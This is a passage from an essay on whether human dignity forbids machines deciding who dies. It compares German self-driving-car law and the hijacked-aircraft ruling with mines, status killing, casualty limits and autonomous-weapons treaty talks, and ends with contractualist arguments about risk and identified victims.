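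The argument from everyone's interests is stronger for the plane. Suppose hijackers aim a plane with 100 passengers at a stadium, where it will kill 1,000 people. If the facts are certain, shooting it down saves those 1,000 people and shortens the passengers' lives by only a few minutes. Anyone who might be in either place has good reason to want the Act. The woman on the pavement would otherwise have lived. If shared interests were enough to justify killing her, they should also have been enough to justify the Act, which the court held that nothing could justify.

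A defender of the commission could reply that a minister chooses to kill particular passengers, while a car follows a program written before anyone knew who the victims would be. If that difference mattered, Germany could have made the Act constitutional by automating it, with missiles that fired at any plane whose behaviour met certain criteria. The court would surely have rejected that too, because it objected to parliament authorising such killings at all, and an automatic system would need the same authorisation.

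Kirchmair draws a more convincing distinction. A missile kills almost everyone on board the aircraft, whereas a car that changes course only alters the chances of a collision and of serious injury. A program may often have to choose between, say, a 30% risk of killing somebody in one group and a 10% risk in another. Kirchmair adds that road users all face similar dangers, so they form a community of risk, unlike airline passengers and spectators in a stadium. He thinks that people who did not know which group they would be in would choose to protect the larger one.

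Kirchmair also discusses a siege at a Moscow theatre, where the authorities used a gas that affected both the hostages and the hostage-takers. The European Court of Human Rights held that using the gas did not violate the right to life, partly because the hostages had a real chance of surviving. Kirchmair admits the comparison is imperfect, because the gas was also meant to save the hostages themselves.

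The appeal to probability works well for most traffic, but it gets weaker as death becomes more certain. Kirchmair suggests that the state's duty to protect life might favour the larger group even when members of the smaller one will almost certainly die. A car that followed this rule would be doing much the same as a missile fired at a hijacked aircraft. Anyone who accepts the aircraft ruling should probably reject his suggestion, unless they find it so obviously right that it gives them reason to doubt the ruling.

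Kirchmair cites the Moral Machine experiment, in which more than two million people answered questions online about self-driving car crashes. Most would sacrifice one person to save five. He doesn't think a survey can settle the law, and the participants weren't asked to consider constitutional limits. Still, the result suggests that the German court's view of dignity is stricter than many people's.

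### What parliament adopted

Germany's law on autonomous driving took effect in July 2021. It requires a driverless vehicle to have an accident-avoidance system that does the following:

- It must be designed to avoid and reduce harm.
- If it can't avoid harming one thing or another, it must give human life the highest priority.
- If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not give their lives different weights on the basis of personal characteristics.

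In its bill for this law, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Straßenverkehrsgesetzes und des Pflichtversicherungsgesetzes* (2021), the German government (Bundesregierung) says that any rule for such dilemmas must respect dignity and the right to life. It argues that general rules are more suitable because parliament could not regulate every individual dilemma. The government therefore invokes dignity while deciding in advance and by category, which the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection treats as an affront to dignity. The law even bars the car from using personal characteristics, which are most of what makes the people in front of it individuals.

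Parliament left out the commission's ban on offsetting victims, but it didn't tell cars to save the larger group either. Kriebitz, Max and Lütge (2022), in *The German Act on Autonomous Driving*, think the law probably follows the constitutional court in refusing to count lives, but they call for a clear statement. (Lütge had served on the commission.) They don't want companies to settle the question, because they think companies lack the moral authority. Kirchmair complains that the omission lets manufacturers settle it. A manufacturer could argue that the rule in the example reduces harm, as the law requires, and a critic could answer that the constitution forbids the turn onto the pavement.

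The government closed one gap with a 2022 decree that prevents driverless cars from treating the lives of other road users as less important than those of their passengers. A Mercedes representative had earlier said that the company's cars would put their occupants' safety first. The European Union adopted similar rules in 2022, including a ban on weighing personal characteristics, but they also don't address the number of lives at stake.

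The law still gives a human "technical supervisor" the power to switch a vehicle off and approve unusual manoeuvres, such as driving past a traffic light stuck on red. But the supervisor need not watch the vehicle constantly and may be responsible for several at once. According to the government's explanation, the car must deal with sudden problems on the road by itself. If the supervisor orders a manoeuvre that would endanger people, the car must refuse and bring itself to a safe state.

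Germany's highest court treats dignity as inviolable, yet the country has allowed machines to act without a human decision in the seconds when someone may die, and in some cases requires them to disobey a human. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that dignity always requires a human to make life-and-death decisions. Critics of the dignity objection can fairly cite it, but not as proof that dignity puts no limits on how the machines are programmed, since the German debate has been largely about what those limits are.

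### Cars and weapons

Heyns answers critics who point to self-driving cars by distinguishing the harm that such cars cause incidentally from the harm done by weapons, which people build in order to kill. One test of the difference is what happens if the victim escapes. The car's rule has worked even better than expected if the woman on the pavement jumps clear, whereas an autonomous weapon has failed if a soldier escapes from it.

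Most road deaths are incidental, which seems a good reason to treat them differently from targeted killings. But that can't be the whole answer for anyone who also accepts the aircraft ruling. A minister who ordered a hijacked plane shot down would be glad if the passengers somehow survived, so their deaths would be incidental in the same sense. The court still held that the state had no right to cause them.

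## Mines, casualty limits and autonomous weapons

War offers the closest comparisons for autonomous weapons because soldiers, unlike road designers, often intend to kill. Armies have long killed people because of the category they belong to, fired at people they could not see, and laid mines that go off without anyone deciding to fire. If these practices are acceptable, opponents of autonomous weapons need to explain what makes these weapons worse.

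### Killing by status

The law of war lets soldiers attack an enemy soldier because of his status, even if he poses no immediate threat. It protects him only once he surrenders, is captured, or is too wounded or sick to fight.

Heller, a law professor who defends autonomous weapons, points out in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* that these rules depend on what attackers can see. A soldier who wants to surrender has no protection until he raises his hands or waves a white flag. Heller calls this the law's "machine logic". He thinks it is a virtue, because people are bad at reading each other's minds and would break a subtler law more often.

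Killing by status conflicts directly with the individual-consideration version of the dignity objection, because the law permits in advance the killing of any member of a large category. It does not conflict with the human-decider version, because a person still pulls the trigger. Whether it conflicts with the object version depends largely on how the soldier came to be in the category. The philosopher Thomas Nagel thought an attacker respects a man by targeting him for something he chose to do, such as becoming a combatant, but a conscript did not choose to become one.

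Skerker and colleagues hold that soldiers give up their right not to be attacked only in favour of other moral agents. They argue that some rights, such as a right to collective security, need institutions to protect them, so everyone has a duty to support just institutions, including foreign ones. Sometimes that means letting officials do what would otherwise violate one's rights. A tourist, for example, has to obey a foreign police officer. In war, soldiers on each side give up their right not to be attacked by the other side's soldiers, who are protecting their own people. The arrangement has to be mutual because no world authority can rule on whose war is just. It doesn't depend on actual consent, and Skerker and colleagues work it out only for volunteers.

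If they are right, an army can kill by status and still respect the people it kills. But they think the permission does not pass to machines. A client who lets an accountant read her financial documents has not agreed to let him send them to another firm, and an executive can't hand his negotiations to his seven-year-old daughter. They say a gun raises no such problem because the soldier who fires it chooses the target.

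### Firing at people nobody has seen

That distinction works better for rifles than for some other weapons. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) objects that someone who activates an autonomous weapon doesn't know exactly what it will strike, or where, or when. Heller (2023), in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, replies that this is true of much ordinary fighting:

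- In *reconnaissance by fire*, soldiers shoot at a place where they suspect the enemy is hiding, to see whether anyone moves or shoots back.
- *Barrage fire* fills an area and is not aimed at a particular target.
- The Mark 46 torpedo, in service since the early 1960s, looks for any submarine in range after a helicopter crew drops it in response to a sonar contact.

In the first two cases, soldiers attack a space and presume that whoever they hit is a lawful target. They can't weigh the circumstances of someone they haven't seen, so under the individual-consideration version, most artillery fire would be wrong. The torpedo is also a problem for Skerker and colleagues. It finds the submarine by itself, so by their reasoning the submarine's crew might complain that they never gave a torpedo permission to attack them.

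Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, defend the human-decider version against these examples. They argue that knowing who the target is differs from understanding what it means to kill someone. A soldier who fires into a wood may not know who is there, but unlike a machine, he knows what a death is and can take responsibility for it.

This is a good answer for the soldier, but it also seems to cover an officer who launches an autonomous weapon, since she too can understand that she is sending it to kill. Heller adds that the officer may feel particularly burdened by releasing something so powerful. The remaining difference is one of degree. A gunner who shells a treeline for ten minutes has a fair idea of what he is doing, whereas an officer who sends a drone to search a whole province for a week has much less of one. The human-decider version therefore gives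 a reason to object to the week-long search, but hardly any to object to a drone that searches the treeline for ten minutes.

### Weapons that fire by themselves

Radar-guided guns on warships, such as the American Phalanx, fire automatically at incoming missiles because a human would be too slow. People seldom object to this on grounds of dignity, because the target is a missile. The guns can still hit people. In 1996 a Japanese destroyer's Phalanx shot down an American aircraft towing a practice target, though both crew members survived. But that was a malfunction or a mistake, which a more accurate gun would avoid.

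Sea mines are a better test because they are meant to sink ships with people aboard. The American Captor mine held a torpedo on the seabed. According to Heller, it distinguished friendly submarines from enemy ones by sound and fired automatically at any Soviet submarine in range. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* dates it to 1979 or earlier and says the United States still has many Quickstrike mines, which also select their own targets.

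Under a strict version of the dignity objection, a machine must never kill without a human decision at the time. The Captor mine violates this rule about as clearly as any autonomous weapon could, because no human decides to fire it at the moment it kills. Schwarz and Renic reply that the Captor is not comparable to the systems that worry critics most, which will use artificial intelligence to identify targets from a much broader set of characteristics. That difference is real, but it concerns how predictable the weapon is, and the rule should apply to simple machines too.

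The Captor mine is weaker evidence of acceptance than it seems, though, because it was meant for a war that never happened, and few people outside navies had any reason to think about it.

### Why states banned anti-personnel mines

Landmines have killed many people. Most states, more than 160 in all, have joined the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, defined as those "designed to be exploded by the presence, proximity or contact of a person".

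All three versions of the dignity objection apply to anti-personnel mines. A mine treats whoever steps on it as a weight, goes off whatever the circumstances, and needs no human decision at the time. The convention's definition seems to follow the human-decider version, because it does not cover a mine that a soldier sets off by command while watching the people in front of it, although the explosion may be identical.

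But the convention gives other reasons. Its preamble says that the mines kill or maim hundreds of people every week, most of them civilians and many children, and go on doing so for years after soldiers lay them. It also mentions the harm to refugees who want to go home and to countries trying to rebuild. It appeals to the rules that attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants and not cause unnecessary suffering, and to the "principles of humanity". It does not mention dignity. The 2008 convention on cluster munitions does, but in connection with the rights of survivors, not with how the weapon came to hit them.

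Most of these reasons would not apply to a mine that spared civilians and switched itself off after the war. The Ottawa ban also excludes anti-vehicle mines, although these too kill people without a human deciding to kill them. So the ban shows that governments will give up a useful automatic weapon, but not that they think automatic killing is wrong in itself. Their commitment to the ban is also insecure. In 2025 Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, all of which border Russia, gave notice that they would leave the convention because of the military threat.

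Most states have banned anti-personnel mines, which respond to people, but states have tolerated the Phalanx, the Captor and the anti-vehicle mine, which respond to missiles, submarines and vehicles. Risk to civilians explains this more simply than respect for persons does. A child can set off an anti-personnel mine by stepping on it, but cannot trigger a Captor, which responds to the sound of a submarine.

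### A permitted number of civilians

The rule of proportionality forbids excessive harm to civilians but sets no numerical limit. Some armies set their own. Before a strike, their analysts estimate how many civilians it will kill, and if the estimate is above the limit, the officer needs permission from someone more senior.

During the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike likely to kill more than 30 civilians, The New York Times reported that July. They proposed more than 50 such strikes, and he approved all of them.

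Israel's limits in Gaza have been more controversial. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike. The Israeli magazine +972 had reported in April 2024 that the permitted number depended on the target's rank, with 15 or 20 for a junior militant and, on several occasions, more than 100 for a senior commander. The army said it assesses the expected harm and advantage for each target individually and does not approve strikes by category.

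Casualty limits are most clearly open to the object version of the dignity objection, because civilians enter the decision only as a number. A human still decides, and the limits mainly determine which one, although a minister who approves all of more than 50 requests may not be adding much judgement. Whether the limits are open to the individual-consideration version depends on how officers use them. A limit adds consideration if it triggers closer scrutiny, but reduces it if officers treat everything below the limit as permitted. The Israeli army's defence assumed that deciding in that second way would be wrong.

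A limit on each strike also does not cap total deaths. If an officer may risk 20 civilian deaths per strike and orders 100 strikes that are each expected to kill 15 civilians, the expected total is 1,500 deaths, even though no strike exceeds the limit.

Skerker and colleagues defend the underlying legal rule. All civilians want their own army to protect them, which it can rarely do without endangering civilians on the other side, and none wants to die for a trivial gain. They can therefore all be taken to accept a rule that allows unintended deaths only when these are unavoidable and the military advantage outweighs them. The argument leaves out people who have no army fighting for them. It also justifies the rule of proportionality but not a fixed limit on deaths, because 15 deaths may be excessive for one target and not for another.

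Critics have attacked casualty limits mainly as breaches of proportionality. They object to how high the limits are and how officers use them, and a machine that weighed each strike more carefully would meet that objection. The limits are still a poor precedent for defenders of such machines, since the people who have examined them most closely often condemn them.

### Are autonomous weapons special?

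Sharkey concludes that autonomous weapons offend human dignity but are not unique in doing so. She sets out three possible positions. The first is that all killing in war violates dignity. The second is that any weapon does so if it causes extreme suffering or humiliation, which would include chemical and nuclear weapons. The third is that autonomous weapons are different because they cannot understand the value of the lives they take. She thinks opponents of autonomous weapons should not rely on dignity alone, because its meaning is so disputed. Her main objection is that machines cannot reliably tell civilians from combatants, and she sees no good reason to expect that they will learn to.

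Her comparison with chemical and nuclear weapons is no argument for allowing autonomous weapons, because a treaty bans chemical weapons and many people regard any use of nuclear weapons as monstrous. The consistency argument depends on practices that people accept on reflection, such as shooting an enemy soldier or shelling his trench.

The philosopher Dieter Birnbacher goes further, rejecting the claim that killing by machine is degrading in itself. Sharkey reports that he objects to "inflationary" uses of the word dignity, which make it stand for the whole of morality or for a feeling of disgust. He would confine it to a short list of individual rights:

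- not to suffer severe humiliation or public contempt;
- to have a minimum of freedom to act and decide;
- to get help in severe need;
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering;
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and at the risk of severe harm.

Nothing on this list requires a human to make the decision to kill. Birnbacher thinks soldiers have little complaint, because they know what war involves and may be able to opt out. Many conscripts can't, however. He is more worried about civilians who live under the threat of weapons they can neither predict nor understand, since prolonged dread can violate dignity much as torture does. But remote-controlled drones can cause the same dread, and an autonomous weapon that stayed far out at sea would not. On his account, whether a weapon violates dignity depends on how an army uses it.

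Kahn's *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* requires the dignity objection to identify a property that all and only autonomous weapons have and that always violates dignity. The precedents show how hard this is. Artillery crews already kill people they cannot see, and mines kill without a human decision at the time, so neither property is unique to autonomous weapons. Failure to distinguish soldiers from civilians may not apply to every future autonomous weapon.

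The demand that the property be unique to autonomous weapons seems too strict. Different acts can be wrong because of the same property, as slavery and torture are, so an objection to autonomous weapons doesn't fail merely because it also condemns mines. Uniqueness matters only to someone who wants to ban autonomous weapons and keep everything else. It is fair to require that the property *always* violate dignity, since anyone who wants a ban without exceptions has to show that it does so in every case.

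Kahn considers the possibility that using a machine to kill people expresses contempt for them. If a university had to clear disease-carrying vermin out of a derelict building, sending in a robot would seem no worse than sending in workers, and perhaps better. Many people would recoil from sending a robot to kill human beings, and one explanation is that it treats the victims like vermin. Kahn grants this for the sake of argument. But people also kill vermin by hand, and that doesn't make every killing by hand contemptuous, so the comparison explains the reaction better than it justifies it.

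Kahn proposes restricting autonomous weapons without banning them. Under this proposal, their use meets a basic standard of respect if the attack is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from others, doesn't target non-combatants and keeps incidental harm to them as low as possible. The machine must behave as a responsible soldier would. This assumes that behaviour is what matters, which anyone who holds the human-decider version of the dignity objection denies.

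### Cold violence

Renic and Schwarz (2023), in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that autonomous weapons are not wholly new and use this as an argument against them. They argue that some of the worst killing in history was calm and orderly, whereas defenders of these weapons often attribute atrocities to rage and fear, which machines do not feel. In the Second Boer War, for example, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and counted their success in a weekly "bag". In Vietnam, American commanders measured progress by the number of enemy dead, which encouraged soldiers to count anyone in loose black clothing as an enemy.

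Renic and Schwarz use the work of the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how ordinary people come to take part in violence. An authority approves the violence, routine breaks it into small tasks that raise no moral questions, and the victims come to seem less than human. Renic and Schwarz think autonomous weapons intensify all three. Operators defer to a computer they don't understand, they have seconds to question it, and they see the target as a pattern in data. An intelligence source said something similar about people American drones were hunting: "They're just a 'selector' to an analyst."

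On this view, the insult to dignity lies in how the system picks its target, because it can't recognise everything that bears on whether a particular person may be killed. The insult isn't in what the missile does to a body, since a remotely piloted drone may fire the same missile. The objection is strong where fighters wear no uniform and live among civilians, but weaker for uniformed soldiers, because the law already directs human attackers to ignore most of those facts. Renic and Schwarz agree that the problem is worst in cities and in counterterrorism.

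Their history is also a problem for the human-decider version. Humans gave the orders and did the killing in every case, so having a human decide was evidently not enough. Renic and Schwarz themselves warn of the misconduct of "human systems". In all of their cases, people were treated as numbers or members of a category, which is the concern of the object and individual-consideration versions. And since few people now defend the Vietnam body count, critics can't cite it as an accepted practice.

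The main dispute between Heller and his opponents is whether understanding death makes killers more restrained. Heller argues in his 2023 article that autonomous weapons do not decide anything, because they carry out rules people have given them. Schwarz and Renic reply in 2025 that critics never supposed machines decide as humans do. They say the worry is that a machine takes over a role that used to depend on human judgement, while the people who remain have less to do. They describe operators of one American targeting system who may approve as many as 80 targets an hour.

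Heller asks in reply why a lack of understanding should lead to more violence. Soldiers who understand death have killed civilians throughout history. He sees no moral argument against machines if their unpredictable errors killed fewer civilians than soldiers' errors. He accepts that his view could turn out to be false and says he would then join the campaign for a ban. He adds that his opponents have not said what would change their minds.

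This is a fair challenge to the claim that autonomous weapons weaken restraint, which evidence could refute, but not to the claim that a machine should not make the decision even when it makes it well. The second claim is not a prediction, so casualty figures could not disprove it. But Heller is right that anyone who holds it must be prepared to accept additional deaths. Schwarz and Renic mostly avoid saying so by doubting that the machines will ever perform as promised.

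### The freedom to hold fire

Shany and Shereshevsky (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, assume that autonomous weapons may follow the law better than soldiers do, but object that such weapons would do nothing more than follow it. The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but never requires it. A machine that attacks every lawful target turns this permission into something like a duty, much as a mandatory death sentence turns the maximum penalty into the only penalty.

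They take an example from George Orwell's memoir of the Spanish Civil War. A man jumped out of an enemy trench and ran along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell had come to shoot fascists, but he did not feel like shooting someone who was visibly "a fellow-creature", and he let him go.

Others use such stories to praise compassion, and then have to explain why it outweighs the cruelty of other soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky try to avoid this problem by valuing the choice itself, whatever the motive, even a whim. They argue that people need to believe their lives are not fully scripted, and that this belief is part of dignity. As long as a human might still decide not to fire, both the attacker and the target can believe that things may turn out differently.

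But an open future includes worse outcomes as well as better ones. A soldier who is free to spare a lawful target is also able to shoot a prisoner, and a prisoner might much prefer a guard whose behaviour was fixed in advance. If choice is valuable whatever people do with it, the ability to shoot prisoners seems valuable too. Shany and Shereshevsky would do better to say that they value the freedom to do less harm than the law allows. The value of choice would then depend on its results, though, and they would have to compare the lives saved by mercy with those lost to fear and anger.

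Their argument also applies to older weapons. Orwell held his fire because he saw the man holding up his trousers. Gunners shelling the trench from five miles away could have chosen not to fire, but not because of anything about that man. Once someone has laid a mine, nobody can make even that choice when it goes off. The freedom that Shany and Shereshevsky want to protect had therefore disappeared from much of warfare before anyone built an autonomous weapon.

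They concede that if autonomous weapons dramatically outperformed people and greatly reduced suffering, this could outweigh the loss of human choice. Theirs is therefore the weaker form of the dignity objection. They also concede that a machine that sometimes spared lawful targets, as people do, would meet part of their complaint, though not clearly all of it, since its mercy would be scripted too. They see few signs that any state plans to build such a machine.

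### Condemning the older practices too

Opponents of autonomous weapons can accept that their objection also applies to the older practices and condemn those too. In its most general form, the objection leads to pacifism. Sharkey cites Andreas Hasenclever, who writes that "human dignity requires the abrogation of war". This position is consistent, but it gives no reason to single out autonomous weapons, and it doesn't help a government whose country has been invaded and which has to choose between sending soldiers and machines.

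A more limited version would condemn particular practices. Most states have already given up anti-personnel mines, and few people would object to abandoning fixed casualty limits. Killing by status would be harder to give up because modern armies depend on it. In 2009 the ICRC published guidance, based on the principles of humanity and military necessity, suggesting that attackers should use the least harmful means available even against lawful targets. This would sometimes mean capturing an enemy soldier instead of killing them, when that could be done safely. According to Shany and Shereshevsky, important states and legal commentators largely rejected this guidance.

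That episode supports both sides. Governments considered a demand for more individual judgment and rejected it, so they accept killing by status not merely out of habit. But their own soldiers do the killing, and the soldiers who die under the rule had no say in it. Someone who thinks it wrong to shoot a bathing soldier who could easily be captured can reasonably keep that view, and can object to a machine that would shoot him every time.

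### The treaty talks

In 2023 António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban autonomous weapons that work without human control and cannot comply with the law of war. As of early December 2026, no such treaty exists. The main talks take place in Geneva, in a group of government experts under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The group works by consensus, so a single country can block agreement. Its task was to draft elements of a possible agreement in time for the convention's review conference in November 2026. Even if every country accepted the draft, they would still have to negotiate the treaty itself. In December 2024, 166 states voted in the General Assembly for additional talks in New York, where no country has a veto.

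Dignity has been more prominent in the campaign for a treaty than in what states have agreed. Under the experts' eleven guiding principles, adopted in 2019, humans must remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons, and the weapons should not be described as if they were human, which is also Heller's advice. The principles refer to "relevant ethical perspectives" but not to dignity. For ethical as well as legal reasons, the ICRC wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people and limit the rest, a distinction similar to the one between anti-personnel and anti-vehicle mines.

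Shany and Shereshevsky think existing law might already require human control. For more than a century, treaties on war have included the Martens clause, which protects people under "the laws of humanity, and the dictates of the public conscience" where no specific rule applies. Human rights law offers firmer support because it protects life and dignity more explicitly. The UN Human Rights Committee has said that weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. But Shany and Shereshevsky warn that states may ignore a rule derived from such general principles, as they did when the ICRC asked them to capture soldiers they could lawfully kill.

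## How the cases differ: unknown victims, shared risk, killing and not saving

Most people accept speed limits high enough to cause some deaths, but they would be appalled if a government picked out the same number of motorists each year and killed them so that everyone else could get to work sooner. Whatever explains this difference may also explain how someone can accept the practices that critics cite and still object to machine decisions. If so, the consistency argument fails at premise 2, because the practices are not comparable to machine decisions.

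One explanation is that nobody knows beforehand who will die because of a speed limit. Another is that the people who run the risk also get the faster journeys. It may also matter that the state lets people die on the roads but doesn't kill them.

### The miner and the guardrail

The economist Thomas Schelling introduced the distinction between statistical and identified lives. According to an article quoted on Econlib, he was interested in why communities often spend millions of dollars to rescue someone trapped in a mine, yet refuse to spend $200,000 on a highway guardrail that would save an average of one life a year. Schelling did not think this was irrational. Running a small risk on the road is different from abandoning a known person in distress, so people may reasonably pay different amounts to avoid each.

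Banzhaf (2014), in *Retrospectives*, traces the term "value of statistical life" to a 1968 essay by Schelling. Schelling hoped to avoid the moral difficulties of valuing life by thinking about risks instead of lives, but Banzhaf thinks this made them worse.

Schelling's contrast helps explain the rule of rescue, but it doesn't show that people are right to follow it. Anyone who wants to justify spending more on the miner has to argue that a driver who will die for lack of a guardrail has a weaker claim to help.

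### Complaints that shrink with the odds

Contractualism, a moral theory that T. M. Scanlon developed, offers such an argument. It holds that an action is right only if one can justify it to each person it affects. To test this, contractualists usually compare the strongest complaint any individual has against each option, without adding up different people's complaints. Scanlon imagines a worker, Jones, who is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room during a World Cup match. Rescuing him requires interrupting the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Millions of viewers would be annoyed, but none has a complaint nearly as serious as his, so the rescuers should interrupt the broadcast. This refusal to treat people as quantities should appeal to anyone who holds the object version of the dignity objection.

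Suppose one policy exposes a million people to a one-in-a-million risk of death, while another is certain to kill one named woman. The expected number of deaths is one in both cases. But if the strength of a complaint depends on the person's prospects beforehand, the woman's complaint is a million times as strong as anyone's complaint against the first policy. In *Contractualism and risk imposition*, Lenman (2008) thinks contractualism seems well placed to explain why people can reasonably accept a risk of harms that nobody may inflict on them directly. He admits that "directly" is hard to define here.

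Contractualists must allow some risk, because almost everything people do could hurt somebody. In *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation*, Fried (2015) argues that principles that never add up harms would rule out all action if people applied them to ordinary activities. A highway authority that gave a veto to whoever will eventually die in a crash would have to close the roads.

Johann Frick's "Contractualism and Social Risk" (2015) develops the view that prospects are what count, which philosophers call *ex ante contractualism*. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, sets out Frick's main example before criticising it. A virus will kill a million children unless the government produces one of these vaccines:

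| Vaccine | Effect | Expected deaths | Strongest complaint beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Saves every child but permanently paralyses one of the child's legs | 0 | Losing the use of a leg |
| 2 | Gives each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed, but otherwise does nothing | 1,000 | A 0.1% risk of death |
| 3 | Saves 999,000 children unharmed, but cannot help 1,000 children whom doctors have identified | 1,000 | Certain death |

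Frick prefers vaccine 2 to vaccine 1, and vaccine 1 to vaccine 3. If full health is worth 10 to Ann, one of the children, life with a paralysed leg 8 and death 0, then vaccine 1 gives her 8 and vaccine 2 gives her 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose vaccine 2, and the same reasoning applies to every other child. If the government chooses vaccine 2, it can tell each family, whatever happens, that it chose what was best for their child on the information it had. It could not say this to the families of the 1,000 children whom vaccine 3 cannot help.

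Under *ex post contractualism*, the strength of a person's complaint depends instead on how they end up. At least one child is practically certain to die under vaccine 2, and that child will have a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg, so the government should choose vaccine 1. Scanlon originally held this view but changed his mind, crediting an early version of Frick's paper. Most parents would probably take the 0.1% risk for their own child, and it seems odd for a government to refuse it on their behalf.

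For drivers, a speed limit resembles vaccine 2. A decision not to fund a cancer drug is closer to vaccine 3, because the patients already have cancer.

### When ignorance shouldn't matter

Critics of Frick think statistical victims have the same claims as identified ones. *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* (Steuwer 2021) discusses a case from the philosopher Michael Otsuka, in which a government must release a hazard to avert a catastrophe. If the government releases it over Florida, Bob Johnson will lose a leg. If it chooses California, the hazard will kill the one resident in forty million who has a certain genetic predisposition. Each Californian faces a tiny risk, so Frick's view seems to favour California. But someone there already has the predisposition, and that person is certain to die if the hazard is released there, even if officials can't find out who it is.

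Rüger makes a similar objection with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages. Zeta is in a box of ordinary glass, and the other 25 are in boxes of thicker glass. The villain will either shoot Zeta dead or shoot at the others, who would survive with permanent injuries that reduce their wellbeing from 10 to 9.5. Contractualists would save Zeta. Suppose instead that the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is in the weak one. Each hostage's expected wellbeing is then 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick has to recommend the killing. Rüger cannot see why hiding the victim's identity should make any difference, and that is hard to dispute.

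Steuwer's solution is to separate people who are already doomed, like the Californian with the gene, from people who will merely be unlucky. If a giant roulette wheel chose the victim, everyone would have a real chance of escaping, and Steuwer would allow the government to take that risk. Otsuka would not, since someone is sure to die either way.

The distinction weakens the claim that nobody knows whom a formula will harm. When Britain adopted the Transplant Benefit Score, some young people were already ill, and their age would count against them under the new ranking. Disabled people in Oregon were in much the same position when the state ranked its treatments. The officials may not have known any names, but the formulas already gave some people worse prospects than others.

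Ex ante contractualism also has trouble when many people are at risk. Frick imagines that the money for rescuing a trapped miner could instead reduce 100 other miners' risk of a fatal accident from 3% to 1%, which would save two of them on average. His view supports the rescue, since nobody else faces certain death. It would still do so with 1,000 other miners, even though reducing their risk would save about twenty. Frick concedes that this goes too far and says that people's overall wellbeing must also count.

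Francis (2024) gives a more extreme example in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*. Someone can save either one Californian from certain death or 800 New Yorkers whom a lottery will pick from eight million. Francis thinks it is surely wrong to let the 800 die because each New Yorker's risk is only one in 10,000. He adds that if wellbeing can give the right answer in such cases, Frick's separate concern with individual complaints seems unnecessary. That conclusion may not hold when the numbers are close. In *Treatment versus prevention in the fight against HIV/AIDS*, Frick considers whether health services may favour people who already have AIDS over a larger number whom prevention would save. Someone could reasonably give patients a little priority, but not the unlimited priority that Francis attacks.

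Many philosophers hold an intermediate view about adding up harms, on which enough cases of paralysis can outweigh one death but no number of migraines can. Horton (2020) argues in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* that such views lead to unacceptable conclusions in cases that involve risk and several decisions. Wu (2021) replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that similar arguments work without risk, so what these views really conflict with is certain assumptions about how choices at different times should fit together.

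Programs make repeated decisions. Francis and Karhu (2023), in *Getting machines to do your dirty work*, calculate that if each self-driving car has a 0.01% chance of facing a certain kind of collision, the chance that none of 100,000 cars will face it is about 0.0045%. The company programming the fleet therefore could not treat the collision as a remote possibility, as a car's owner could.

Ex post contractualists can't look only at the total, however. Steuwer imagines a chemical that would save every Californian from losing a finger but give each a one-in-forty-million risk of death. The chance of at least one death is about 63% across the state but only about 1% in a county of 450,000 people. An ex post view could therefore forbid the state to use the chemical but allow every small county to, although each resident would face the same risk. Neither theory seems right about every case,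 but not knowing who will die is clearly not enough to justify a death.

### Who takes the risk and who benefits

Vaccine 2 is easy to defend because every child bears the risk and gets the benefit, unlike a steering rule for cars that shifts danger onto people who walk alone.

By this standard, speed limits are easier to justify to drivers than to children on foot. Health rationing is fairly easy to justify, since almost anyone may fall ill and everyone gains from a budget that goes further. But the risk of losing out because of a low quality-of-life score is not shared evenly, since a person with a lifelong disability bears it from the start. People who always use a ventilator are in a similar position under New York's triage protocol. A rule about age is easier to defend, because people who live long enough will be favored by it at one age and disfavored at another, but that doesn't justify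 the rule to someone who dies at 31 waiting for a liver.

People rarely actually consent to these policies, so philosophers ask whether they would. Steuwer gives little weight to consent that someone would give only out of ignorance. The Californian with the fatal gene would agree to releasing the hazard only because she did not know she had the gene. By contrast, a careful driver can know everything about her own situation and still not know whether she will crash. If she accepts that risk in exchange for faster journeys, her consent carries more weight.

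Even when a risk was fair to impose, the people it harms may have a claim afterwards. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualism cannot explain why victims of useful but risky practices should receive compensation. If the policy was justified to a man beforehand, it is unclear what he can complain about when it injures him. Anyone who believes society owes him compensation must think the outcome matters as well as his earlier prospects.

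Sharing a risk also does less to justify a death when the state does the killing. Germany's constitutional court rejected the idea that airline passengers consent to the state shooting down their plane. People can avoid a mandatory death sentence by not committing murder, yet courts still required individual consideration of each defendant. In war, an enemy conscript gets no benefit from the weapon that kills him. Skerker and colleagues can argue that he benefits from rules that let each side defend its people, but that benefit is much less direct than a driver's getting home ten minutes earlier.

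### Killing and failing to save

Philippa Foot argued in 1967 that the duty not to harm people is generally stronger than the duty to help them. A doctor with a scarce drug may give it to five patients who each need a fifth of the supply, even if this leaves nothing for a sixth who needs all of it. But as Francis and Karhu report, Foot thought it wrong to save five patients with a gas if making it would send lethal fumes into someone else's room. Five people live and one dies in both cases, but the sixth patient dies of an illness, whereas the fumes kill someone who was in no danger from illness.

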